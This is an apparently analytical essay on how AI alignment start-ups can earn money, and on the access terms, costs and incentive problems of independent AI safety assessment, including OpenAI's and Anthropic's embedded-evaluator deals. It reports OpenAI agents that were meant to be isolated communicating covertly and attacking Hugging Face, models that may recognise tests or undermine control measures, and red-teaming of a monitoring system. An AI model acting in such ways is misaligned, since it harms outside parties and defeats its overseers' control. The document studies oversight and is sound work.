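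One participant asked why the founders had set up a company rather than a charity. Gorman had occasionally asked Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AI systems people were building. When he answered that DeepMind, OpenAI and the other large developers would put it in, she would ask about everybody else building AI, and the company was meant to reach them.

The same participant asked why anyone would buy the product if governments did not require it. The founders compared it to the design software that engineers use for bridges and skyscrapers, which sells without a legal mandate because engineers want their structures to be sound. They thought companies would pay to avoid settlements and bad publicity. Tsoy later modeled this incentive mathematically. It applies only to harm that costs the customer money.

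Two readers of *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* wanted more detail than the founders gave. One downvoted the post because it claimed a breakthrough without explaining what had changed. The other asked which systems the company could already align and roughly what it would charge, giving a language model with 20 billion parameters as an example. Armstrong told the second reader to contact Gorman on LinkedIn. Like Arrow's buyer, both readers could not value the idea without seeing it.

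A third reader doubted that companies would buy alignment by itself. AI companies try to limit how many outsiders see their algorithms, so a supplier that also handled bias and privacy, which clients already paid for, would find it easier to sell its services. The reader also thought the start-up needed salespeople as much as researchers. A follow-up comment suggested a partnership with an established consultancy, and the founders agreed.

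A questioner also asked Armstrong how anyone would know that the problem was solved. Armstrong replied that confidence would have to come from understanding the algorithm and proving theorems about it, supported by tests, inspection of the AI's internal workings and failed attempts to break it. The questioner thought most of these methods were familiar. None of them would give a customer a failure rate that a contract could guarantee.

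In September 2023 the company announced an algorithm called ACE that had learned to play a simple video game in which the player avoids monsters and collects a coin (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023, *CoinRun*). The game is a useful test because the coin is always at the lower right during training, so an AI player tends to learn to run there and often ignores the coin when testers move it (Kahn, 2023, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*).

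ACE looks for differences between its training data and new data, generates two candidates for its real objective, and checks which fits the new data better. It repeats this until it finds an objective that fits. It needed 50 examples with the coin in a new place, after which it collected the coin 72% of the time. The best previous system collected it 59% of the time, only slightly better than random play.

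This was progress on a recognised problem, but it was far from a product. A bank could not tell from a 13-point improvement in a game with monsters and coins whether ACE would stop its chatbot from misquoting overdraft fees. Kahn mentions possible uses in robotics and content moderation but no customer.

Gorman told Kahn that a patent on ACE was pending. The company had just raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24m. That would pay six engineers $120,000 each for a year and leave almost nothing for a patent lawsuit against a large developer.

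Aligned AI had given away other work, including a tool it released in 2022 for spotting prompts designed to get around ChatGPT's safety rules. According to the company's own account in Silicon Canals' *Aligned AI’s breakthrough enables AI systems to “think” in human-like concepts*, the tool is open source, and the company won a prize in 2023 for an algorithm that keeps gender bias out of a language model's text.

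In August 2025 Aligned AI introduced AI Chaperones, which uses a large language model to detect when a person is forming a one-sided emotional attachment to a chatbot. The product is much closer to a guardrail than to the general solution Armstrong had proposed. By November the company was promoting a podcast in which Gorman criticised the secrecy of technology companies. ACE may have had technical limits, or the start-up may have found, as its readers had warned, that companies would rather pay for help with a problem they already recognised.

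### Why one price leaves half the deployers out

Suppose a start-up has a method that works. One hundred deployers could use it, and copying it costs nothing. The method would save each deployer a different amount, spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, so its total value to them is about $5m.

If the start-up has to charge everyone the same price, the most profitable price is $50,000. Half the deployers buy, and the start-up earns $2.5m. It would earn $2.4m with either 40 customers at $60,000 or 60 customers at $40,000.

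The 50 deployers that do not buy would have gained $25,000 each on average, so the price prevents $1.25m of benefit that would have cost nothing to provide. The loss is larger if the method also protects outsiders. For example, if each deployer that adopted it spared the public $20,000 of harm, the loss would rise by $1m, to $2.25m.

Free release would reach all 100 deployers and earn nothing. A start-up that expected to earn nothing would probably not have invented the method, unless a charity or a government had paid for the research. Other arrangements do better than either extreme:

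| Arrangement | Deployers using the method | Benefit to deployers, before payment | Start-up's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $50,000 | 50 | $3.75m | $2.5m |
| $50,000 for high-value deployers, $25,000 for the rest | 75 | $4.69m | $3.13m |
| Free release | 100 | $5m | $0 |
| Free release after a funder pays $2.5m | 100 | $5m | $2.5m |

Charging two prices helps both sides, but the start-up has to know which deployers value the method most. Company size is a rough guide. If a large bank and a village credit union install the same chatbot, the bank has far more to lose from the chatbot's mistakes.

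If a funder bought the method for $2.5m and released it, the start-up would be no worse off and every deployer would be better off. The prizes that the Social Market Foundation proposed for Britain could work this way. Setting the amount is hard because the start-up knows more than the funder about how good the method is and has an incentive to overstate its quality.

The deployers could also buy the method together. If each paid half of what the method was worth to it, the start-up would again receive $2.5m and all 100 deployers would gain. But each would be tempted to understate its benefit or let the others pay.

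All of this assumes that the method keeps working. If a new generation of models makes it useless after four months, and customers pay for only those months of a $50,000 annual licence, the start-up earns about $833,000 instead of $2.5m. If the research cost $1m, the start-up loses money. A short useful life pushes sellers towards products they can keep updating, such as monitoring, and away from single inventions, however useful.

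### Giving a method away

Volvo is the usual example of a company that put safety ahead of licence fees. It introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use its patent for free. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety and encourages them to found start-ups, claims that sharing the patent reduced Volvo's market share and saved an estimated one million lives.

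The estimate is better evidence that seat belts save lives than that opening patents does. Volvo's patent would have expired around the end of the 1970s anyway, and other manufacturers might have paid for licences or designed around it before then. Free access can be credited only with the lives saved by earlier adoption, which are fewer and harder to estimate. Volvo also made its money from cars, so it could give the belt design away and still profit from a reputation for safety. An alignment start-up that gave away its only product would have no other product to profit from.

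A patent pledge is looser: the owner keeps its patents but promises not to enforce them against certain users. In 2014, Tesla promised not to sue anyone who used its electric-vehicle patents in good faith. Under terms it later published, a company that asserted its own patents against Tesla could lose that protection. BlueDot Impact also cites Tesla, but incorrectly credits it with giving away all its electric-vehicle patents. In 2019, Toyota offered free licences to thousands of hybrid-vehicle patents and charged carmakers for technical help in using its systems.

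In 2024 OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively, but the pledge does not cover anyone who threatens a legal claim against OpenAI or does something that harms the company or its users. A start-up that relied on the pledge could lose its protection if OpenAI read "harms" broadly. An irrevocable licence for a named safety method, with no such exception, would protect the start-up much more reliably.

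Patent pools deal with a different problem, which arises when a product needs patents from several owners. Suppose the method in the example depended on two patents and each owner set its own fee. Each would charge about $33,000, ignoring how its fee reduced the other's sales. The total price would be about $67,000, only 33 deployers would buy, and the owners would share $2.2m. If they pooled the patents and sold one licence for $50,000, 50 deployers would buy and the owners would share $2.5m. With ten separate owners, the total price would reach about $91,000 and only nine deployers would buy.

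Owners of patents on the MPEG-2 video format formed a pool of this kind in the 1990s so that manufacturers could get one licence instead of negotiating with each owner. A pool makes sense for alignment only if many companies hold patents that the same product needs. It doesn't cover secret methods, and a single owner with a good patent doesn't need one.

A company can also publish a method and sell something that goes with it. In the example, a start-up that released its method for free could still earn $2.5m if one deployer in five bought a support contract that brought in $125,000 of profit. Publication then works as advertising, because every new user is a possible customer. But a larger competitor can offer support for the same free method.

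Free release also reaches fewer companies than in the simple calculation. If installing the method took $20,000 of an engineer's time, a fifth of the deployers would still not install it. BlueDot Impact gives the example of WhatsApp, which built mature encryption research into a product with billions of users, most of whom would never have installed encryption software themselves.

BlueDot Impact concedes that start-ups have a reason to hide what they learn, but argues that hidden research is better than research that never happens. The argument depends on start-ups bringing new people and money into the field. If a researcher leaves a university where she would have published her method, and instead develops it in secret at a start-up, other deployers are worse off.

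### Eric Ho's list and Goodfire

Eric Ho's *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, from late 2023, listed businesses that he thought could make money and reduce the risks of AI. Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruitment software company, and left because he was worried about catastrophic risk. He guessed, by analogy with finance and cybersecurity, that companies would spend a mid-to-high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. On $100bn of AI spending, that would be roughly $5bn to $9bn.

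Most of his ideas were for testing and monitoring. He proposed software to manage test cases for language models, red-teaming by subscription, and a service that would track a client's compliance and check for dangerous capabilities. Other ideas were closer to alignment, such as a framework that would limit an AI agent to actions its developer had approved in advance, and a company that would hire experts to label training data.

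Ho did not propose to patent any of these, and he acknowledged the competition. Non-profits already offered free evaluations, several AI-monitoring start-ups had raised between $50m and $100m, and software companies such as Datadog already had the customers. The large developers wanted red-teaming, evaluations and labelled data, but he thought the market was small because there were so few of these developers, even if each contract was valuable.

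He also proposed interpretability software, which he expected to sell to companies that needed to explain their models' decisions. He thought the field was at an early stage and that the software would probably have to be open source, with the company charging for support, security and services.

Ho pursued that idea when he co-founded Goodfire in 2024 to build interpretability tools. In 2025 the company raised $50m from investors that included Anthropic. Goodfire has openly released some of its tools for examining Meta's Llama models, much as the list suggested, so it has to make money from things a rival cannot download, chiefly the skill of its researchers. Its venture funding was far more than Aligned AI's $730,000, and it let Goodfire spend on research well before it had to rely on sales.

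Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, warned in a comment that profit could pull such companies away from their purpose. In its example, a start-up sets out to test the most advanced models because they pose the greatest risk. It soon finds that only a few developers make them, while many ordinary companies will pay for tests of much less dangerous systems. Each step towards the easier customers seems reasonable and is easy to justify as a way to fund safety research later.

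Ho replied that the founders' choice of investors and the company's culture mattered a great deal. Apart's *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* more specifically advises founders to take investment late, keep control of the company and not grow quickly until its income depends on the safety work. A version of the problem is built into Goodfire's product, because a tool that helps engineers find out why a model lies can also help them make it more capable, and a customer may be paying mainly for the second use.

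### Competing with the developer, or selling to it

A safety start-up's most dangerous competitor may be the developer of the model it is trying to protect. Apart contrasts more than $67bn of yearly investment in AI with $250m for AI safety and treats the gap as an opportunity. A reader pointed out that the larger figure must include a lot of work on reliability, security and monitoring, a point accepted in the reply. Developers already do much of this work and can include it in the price of the model.

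If the developer adds a feature that gives each of the 100 deployers in the earlier example 60% of the benefit of the start-up's method at no extra charge, the start-up can sell only the remaining 40%. Its best price falls from $50,000 to $20,000, and its income falls from $2.5m to $1m. Every deployer now gets some protection, and the deployers' total benefit rises from $3.75m to $4.5m.

But if the start-up expects this competition and its method would cost $1.5m to develop, it will not develop the method, and the deployers will have only the developer's version, worth $3m. Competition from the developer therefore spreads safer practice once the start-up has done its research, but can hold it back if the start-up has yet to do that research.

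A start-up has an advantage where the developer cannot see the problem. BlueDot Impact compares AI safety to card payments, where the bank, the card network and the shop's payment processor can each stop fraud. A company that uses models from three developers may want one monitoring tool for all of them, and it may not want each developer to be the only judge of its own model.

Larger companies often buy start-ups that reach this point. Cisco, which makes network equipment, bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 and used its technology in Cisco AI Defense, a product for testing and protecting AI systems. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, bought Protect AI in 2025 and put its technology into a similar product, Prisma AIRS. That same year, Check Point, another security company, agreed to buy Lakera, one of Apart's examples of a commercial safety company.

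These buyers have large sales teams, and businesses already trust them with security, so a tool can reach far more companies after the sale than its inventor could have reached alone. None of the buyers depends on selling a leading language model of its own, and their customers use a mixture of models, so they have good reason to keep supporting all the main developers' models. The disadvantage is that companies that wanted only the tool now have to consider a larger package.

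OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced in March 2026, is different because the buyer is a developer. Promptfoo makes open-source software that tests AI applications for weaknesses, whichever developer's model they use. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies' AI agents, and to continue the open-source version. Promptfoo's licence lets anyone, including OpenAI's rivals, keep, modify and share the code it has already released. But OpenAI will decide who gets new tests and how soon, and a bank that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's now relies on a tool that OpenAI owns.

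The effect of such a purchase depends heavily on who can use the method afterwards. Suppose 40 of the 100 deployers rent their models from the developer that buys the start-up, and their valuations of the method have the same spread as everyone else's. If the developer gives the method to those 40 for free and withholds it from the rest, the total benefit falls from $3.75m to $2m. If it also sells the method to the other 60 at $50,000, 30 of them buy it and the total benefit rises to $4.25m.

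The developer would give up $1.5m from those 30 sales if it cut off its rivals' customers. It would do so only if it expected exclusive safety features to win it more than $1.5m of profit from new business, which is more likely when customers care more about safety. A start-up founder who wants the method to remain available can make that a condition of the sale, or release the code under an open licence before a buyer arrives.

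## What an independent assessment costs and what the contract allows

Even an assessor that no developer owns needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or its training records. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI acted voluntarily when it let outsiders investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The terms of the agreement between developer and assessor, and the funding for the work, largely determine what the assessor can find out and what the public learns.

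The attack took place in July, during OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined in. The investigators came from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

### From contract to report

The investigation dealt mostly with the week from 7 to 13 July, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces part of METR's report. It left out earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's efforts to fix what had gone wrong, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI's customers could therefore learn from the report what the agents did that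 week, but not whether the company had dealt with the cause.

Three people did the work, two from METR and one from Redwood. OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Other external reviewers have had anything from no time before a model's release to more than 20 working days. A longer visit lets assessors design their own tests and repeat those that go wrong, but it takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

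The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons through a task. At 20 minutes each, reading all the transcripts would take about 430 hours, but three people working eight hours a day for six days have only 144 hours in total.

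They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Such errors are harder to catch when an agent reports finding nothing. If an agent reports that a transcript contains a plan to attack a server, a person can open the transcript and check, but confirming that 500 transcripts contain nothing of interest requires reading all of them.

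Most outside assessments have tested a model rather than reconstructed an incident. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chains of thought. OpenAI also answered questions about its key safety claims.

Such tests can miss a great deal even when the assessor has the right model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo points out that a model can do harm inside the company before release, and that the danger also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every use. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in actual use.

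Interviews can fill some of these gaps. If an engineer tells an assessor that a monitor was off for a weekend, the assessor knows which logs to request. But under its later agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm the engineer's account and the logs were unavailable, Apollo could not publish the account, but it could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

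The developer usually reviews the report before publication. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR published its findings without seeing OpenAI's own report on the incident.

The rules had been stricter two months earlier, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR disclosed. In 2025, according to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), assessors shared their pre-release results with OpenAI under confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI had the final say over its system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests.

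If the contract lets the developer decide whether a report is published, the published results are hard to interpret. Suppose ten assessors each test a model, three find serious faults, and the developer blocks those three reports. The public sees seven favourable reports, all accurate, and has no way to know about the other three. Letting the developer remove confidential details does less damage, provided the assessor can say that something is missing and whether it matters.

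*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication. Some delay is reasonable because if an assessor has found a way around a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately could help attackers. But if the model is already on sale, customers remain exposed during the delay without knowing it. A fixed deadline would limit that exposure and give the developer a reason to hurry.

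### What the work costs

Two cost figures are attributed to METR's October 2026 proposal for assessing alignment. The six days spent on the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for the use of AI models, and a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10m.

The first figure is about $22,000 per investigator per day at OpenAI. At the same rate, three people working for two months would use just under $3m in credits. The $10m estimate must therefore allow for a larger team, heavier use of AI models or substantial other costs. Computing is expensive partly because the AI agents that read the transcripts use so much of it. A tighter budget would mean reading fewer transcripts or using cheaper models that miss more.

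The developer often supplies the computing for an assessment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for model use. An assessor that takes no fee can still depend on a developer for its largest expense. If the tokens run out partway through an assessment, it has to stop, find another source of money or ask the developer for more.

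METR raised commitments of about $71m in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That was a large increase for an organisation that had sought about $5m for each of its 2026 workstreams (METR, 2025). At $10m each, $71m would pay for only about seven investigations, and METR also wants to track how far AI can improve itself, evaluate monitoring systems and investigate other incidents.

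Some evaluators raise money from investors instead. Vals AI, a start-up that evaluates models commercially, reportedly raised $40m in 2026. But most of the evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic now rely on are non-profits, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026), a repost of a CNBC article. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the evaluators need "a viable business model".

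Under their agreement, Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Together that is an average of at least $400m a year, more than five times METR's $71m. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, which creates a conflict of interest, though Anthropic said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

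### Six agreements

Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement on 18 September 2026, six days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It later made a separate arrangement for six METR researchers, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes, citing TechCrunch. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is the interpretability company that Eric Ho co-founded.

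The table lists the main terms as the parties and the press have described them. A dash marks a point that those descriptions do not specify. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, often from partway through training.

| Agreement | Payer | Duration | Access to models | Access to staff | Right to publish or redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic pays Accenture; each expects to invest at least $1bn | Five years | Evaluation and red-teaming of Anthropic's models | – | – |
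| Anthropic and METR | METR, from its own funds | – | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk assessment teams have | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Anthropic has no veto; it may request removals in narrow categories |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | –; OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Four months | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | Two public reports; OpenAI may request removal of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
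| OpenAI and METR | METR accepts no payment | – | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | METR can publish after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | No payment; OpenAI covers computing | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Transluce controls its report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
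| OpenAI and Goodfire | – | – | The internal workings of models during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire will publish some findings |

METR's two agreements differ considerably. At Anthropic, its researchers have company laptops and office space, and can look into whatever seems important. Anthropic can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture, but METR can describe what kind of information was removed and say whether it thinks removing it was justified.

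At OpenAI, METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in a single reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR will set its own priorities within that run, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR could find a serious fault in that run, but finding none would reveal little about OpenAI's other models.

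Anthropic has three tiers of assessors, each with different terms. Only METR has been in the highest tier so far. Assessors in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without permission. In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. A statement that "independent experts" have assessed an Anthropic model could refer to assessors in any of these tiers.

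Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest published account of an OpenAI agreement. Transluce's staff will work on site and check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI must approve the staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. They will see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and OpenAI's documents on why it considers its models safe. They can ask for more, and Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

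The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because a company may use a model internally for months before the public can. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its users, it could not mention this in the public report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The committee could press OpenAI to act on the finding, but outsiders could not tell whether it had done so.

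Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the measures meant to keep them aligned or under control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists its questions, including whether training rewards such behaviour and whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally. Apollo will have relevant code, data and records of the models' reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but an assessor may be unable to tell why a document was withheld without seeing it.

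Goodfire's agreement looks least like an independent assessment. Its researchers will help OpenAI debug its models during training, and their main audience is OpenAI's staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the agreement closely resembles contract work. It may still change a model's behavior more than a public report would, because the people who receive the findings can retrain the model.

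### The dispute over "employee-like access"

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This gives employees a reason not to contact Apollo about something a manager would prefer to hide.

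OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, wrote that OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

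Deep access to a few systems can be very useful, but it isn't what an employee has, and Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, particularly since OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's promise. He finds it plausible that they meet OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September. On the published terms, he is right on both points. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes much closer to what Altman described.

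OpenAI does have reason to be careful, because each additional person with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. The risk of theft justifies screening assessors and making them use company laptops, but it is a weaker reason to restrict whom they can talk to once they have passed screening and are working in the building.

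The dispute had already become more bitter in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. It said they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed it had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

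OpenAI disputed their account. It said it remained committed to embedded assessors and was finalising contracts with them. The two explanations may describe the same conduct, since an employee who gives an evaluator more information than company policy allows both breaks the policy and helps the evaluator. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the employees shared, whether the rules clearly prohibited sharing it and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches before.

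The dismissals could make assessments less informative, whatever OpenAI's motive. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but a worried employee has little to gain by volunteering information to an assessor. It would help if OpenAI guaranteed in writing that it would not punish staff for answering an approved assessor's questions, especially if the guarantee also covered staff who approached the assessor first.

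Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. The next agreements will test that claim. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce's first six weeks do not end until mid-January.

METR has meanwhile completed other work at both companies. In October it reported on a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. Exercises like this can improve safety directly, because OpenAI can fix each weakness found, but they do not show how many remain. On 5 November METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report on automated AI research.

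### How much a finding can support

Because access varies so much, a favourable report means little unless readers know how the assessor reached its conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, to make this clear. An audit at the lowest level examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest level, auditors check a company continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company tries to deceive them. In general, auditors can give stronger assurance if they have more access and more time, and rely less on the company's word.

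The levels describe how thorough an audit is, not how safe the company is. A developer could receive a favourable report at AAL-1 and a damning one at AAL-3, and the AAL-3 report would be the better guide to the company's safety.

Transluce's pilot belongs near the bottom of this scale because it is short, it covers only selected tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. It could support a statement like "these three tests often miss deception in this released model", but it couldn't show that OpenAI's models are free of deception. METR's access at Anthropic could support broader conclusions, for example about whether staff follow the company's safety procedures. That would still fall short of AAL-4, because ordinary employees can't be sure that their employer hides nothing from them.

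One of the claims that Apollo Research will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. How much the assessment can establish depends on details such as how many transcripts Apollo examines. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI has 3 million transcripts of internal use and Apollo finds no attempts in a random sample of 3,000. Apollo can then be 95% confident that attempts occur in fewer than about one transcript in 1,000, but there could still be almost 3,000 attempts in the full set.

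If Apollo's method detects only half of all attempts, the limit rises to about one in 500, or almost 6,000 attempts. To lower it to one in 10,000 with the same method, Apollo would have to examine about 60,000 transcripts, at roughly 20 times the cost. If OpenAI chose the 3,000 transcripts itself, these calculations would not apply, and Apollo could report only that it had found no attempts in those transcripts.

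## What happens when the assessed company chooses and pays the assessor

A developer can influence an assessment before it begins, because the developer usually chooses the assessor. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluation of AI normally begins when the developer either invites an assessor in or commissions and pays for the work. In a client-pays model, the assessed company both chooses and pays its assessor. Most company audits and credit ratings also work this way.

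An assessor chosen and paid by the company it assesses may soften a finding to keep the client. The company may also collect several honest findings and publish only the best, which economists call rating shopping. This can mislead the public even if every assessor is honest, so making assessors more honest does not prevent it.

### Why an assessor might soften a finding

Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor earns £200,000 a year in profit from a chatbot vendor and expects to keep the contract for five years. It finds a serious fault, and the vendor makes clear that it will hire someone else unless the report calls the fault minor. Refusing would cost the assessor £1m in profit. If it agrees, there is a 5% chance that an accident will expose the false report and cost it £10m in lost business, an average loss of £500,000. Agreeing is therefore more profitable, unless the chance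 of exposure rose above 10% or the expected profit from the contract fell below £500,000.

An assessor that charges nothing can face the same choice, because it still needs the developer's permission to come back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had admitted to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

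An assessor can also please its clients by setting a test that reveals very little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Alessandro Lizzeri (1999) analysed a market with a single certifier that sets its own fee and decides how much to disclose. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to be worth any amount from £0 to £100,000 to a bank, and only its vendor knows the value. The certifier offers a certificate to any vendor that pays £49,000. Banks assume that a chatbot without a certificate is worthless, and they pay the average value, £50,000, for one with a certificate. Every vendor therefore buys a certificate, the certifier keeps nearly all the money, and the banks learn nothing about which chatbots are better.

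This certifier never lies, but its certificate is valuable only because buyers think badly of a company without one. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to disclose everything, but that result depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion from whatever they see.

### Rating shopping in numbers

Suppose a model's true safety score is 60 and the pass mark is 70. Each assessor measures the score with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of results fall between 50 and 70. A single assessor has a 16% chance of passing the model. If the developer hires five assessors whose errors are independent, the chance that all five fail the model is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so the developer has a 58% chance of getting at least one pass to publish.

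| Assessors hired | Chance of at least one pass | Average of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 60 |
| 2 | 29% | 66 |
| 3 | 40% | 68 |
| 5 | 58% | 72 |
| 10 | 82% | 75 |

A safer model, with a true score of 80, passes a single assessment 84% of the time and almost always passes at least one of five. If half of all models have a true score of 60 and half have a true score of 80, 16% of the models that pass a single assessment are the less safe ones. If every developer hires five assessors and publishes the best result, that share rises to 37%.

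If the developer had to publish all five assessments, readers would have much better evidence than any one assessor could provide, because the average for a model with a true score of 60 would reach 70 only about 1% of the time.

A developer can get the same advantage from one assessor by asking for repeated tests and publishing only the last result. It gains less from choosing among several assessors if they all use the same test, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

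Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, found that companies have the most reason to shop for ratings when a product is hard to assess, because honest raters then disagree more. In the example, cutting the standard deviation of assessors' scores from 10 points to 5 would lower the chance of passing from 16% to 2% with one assessor, and from 58% to 11% with five. AI is probably one of the harder products to assess, because tests of whether a model is deceptive are new and assessors disagree about how to run them.

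Softening and shopping can also occur together. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which some investors take ratings at face value. Investors can be worse off with two rating agencies than with one, because an issuer that dislikes the first agency's rating can buy one from the other. Ratings also become more generous in a boom, when more investors are trusting and an agency risks less by being wrong.

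### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for this information, but in 1970 Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), continued to charge investors until 1974, when it also began to charge issuers.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The increase was limited to bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain from giving higher ratings.

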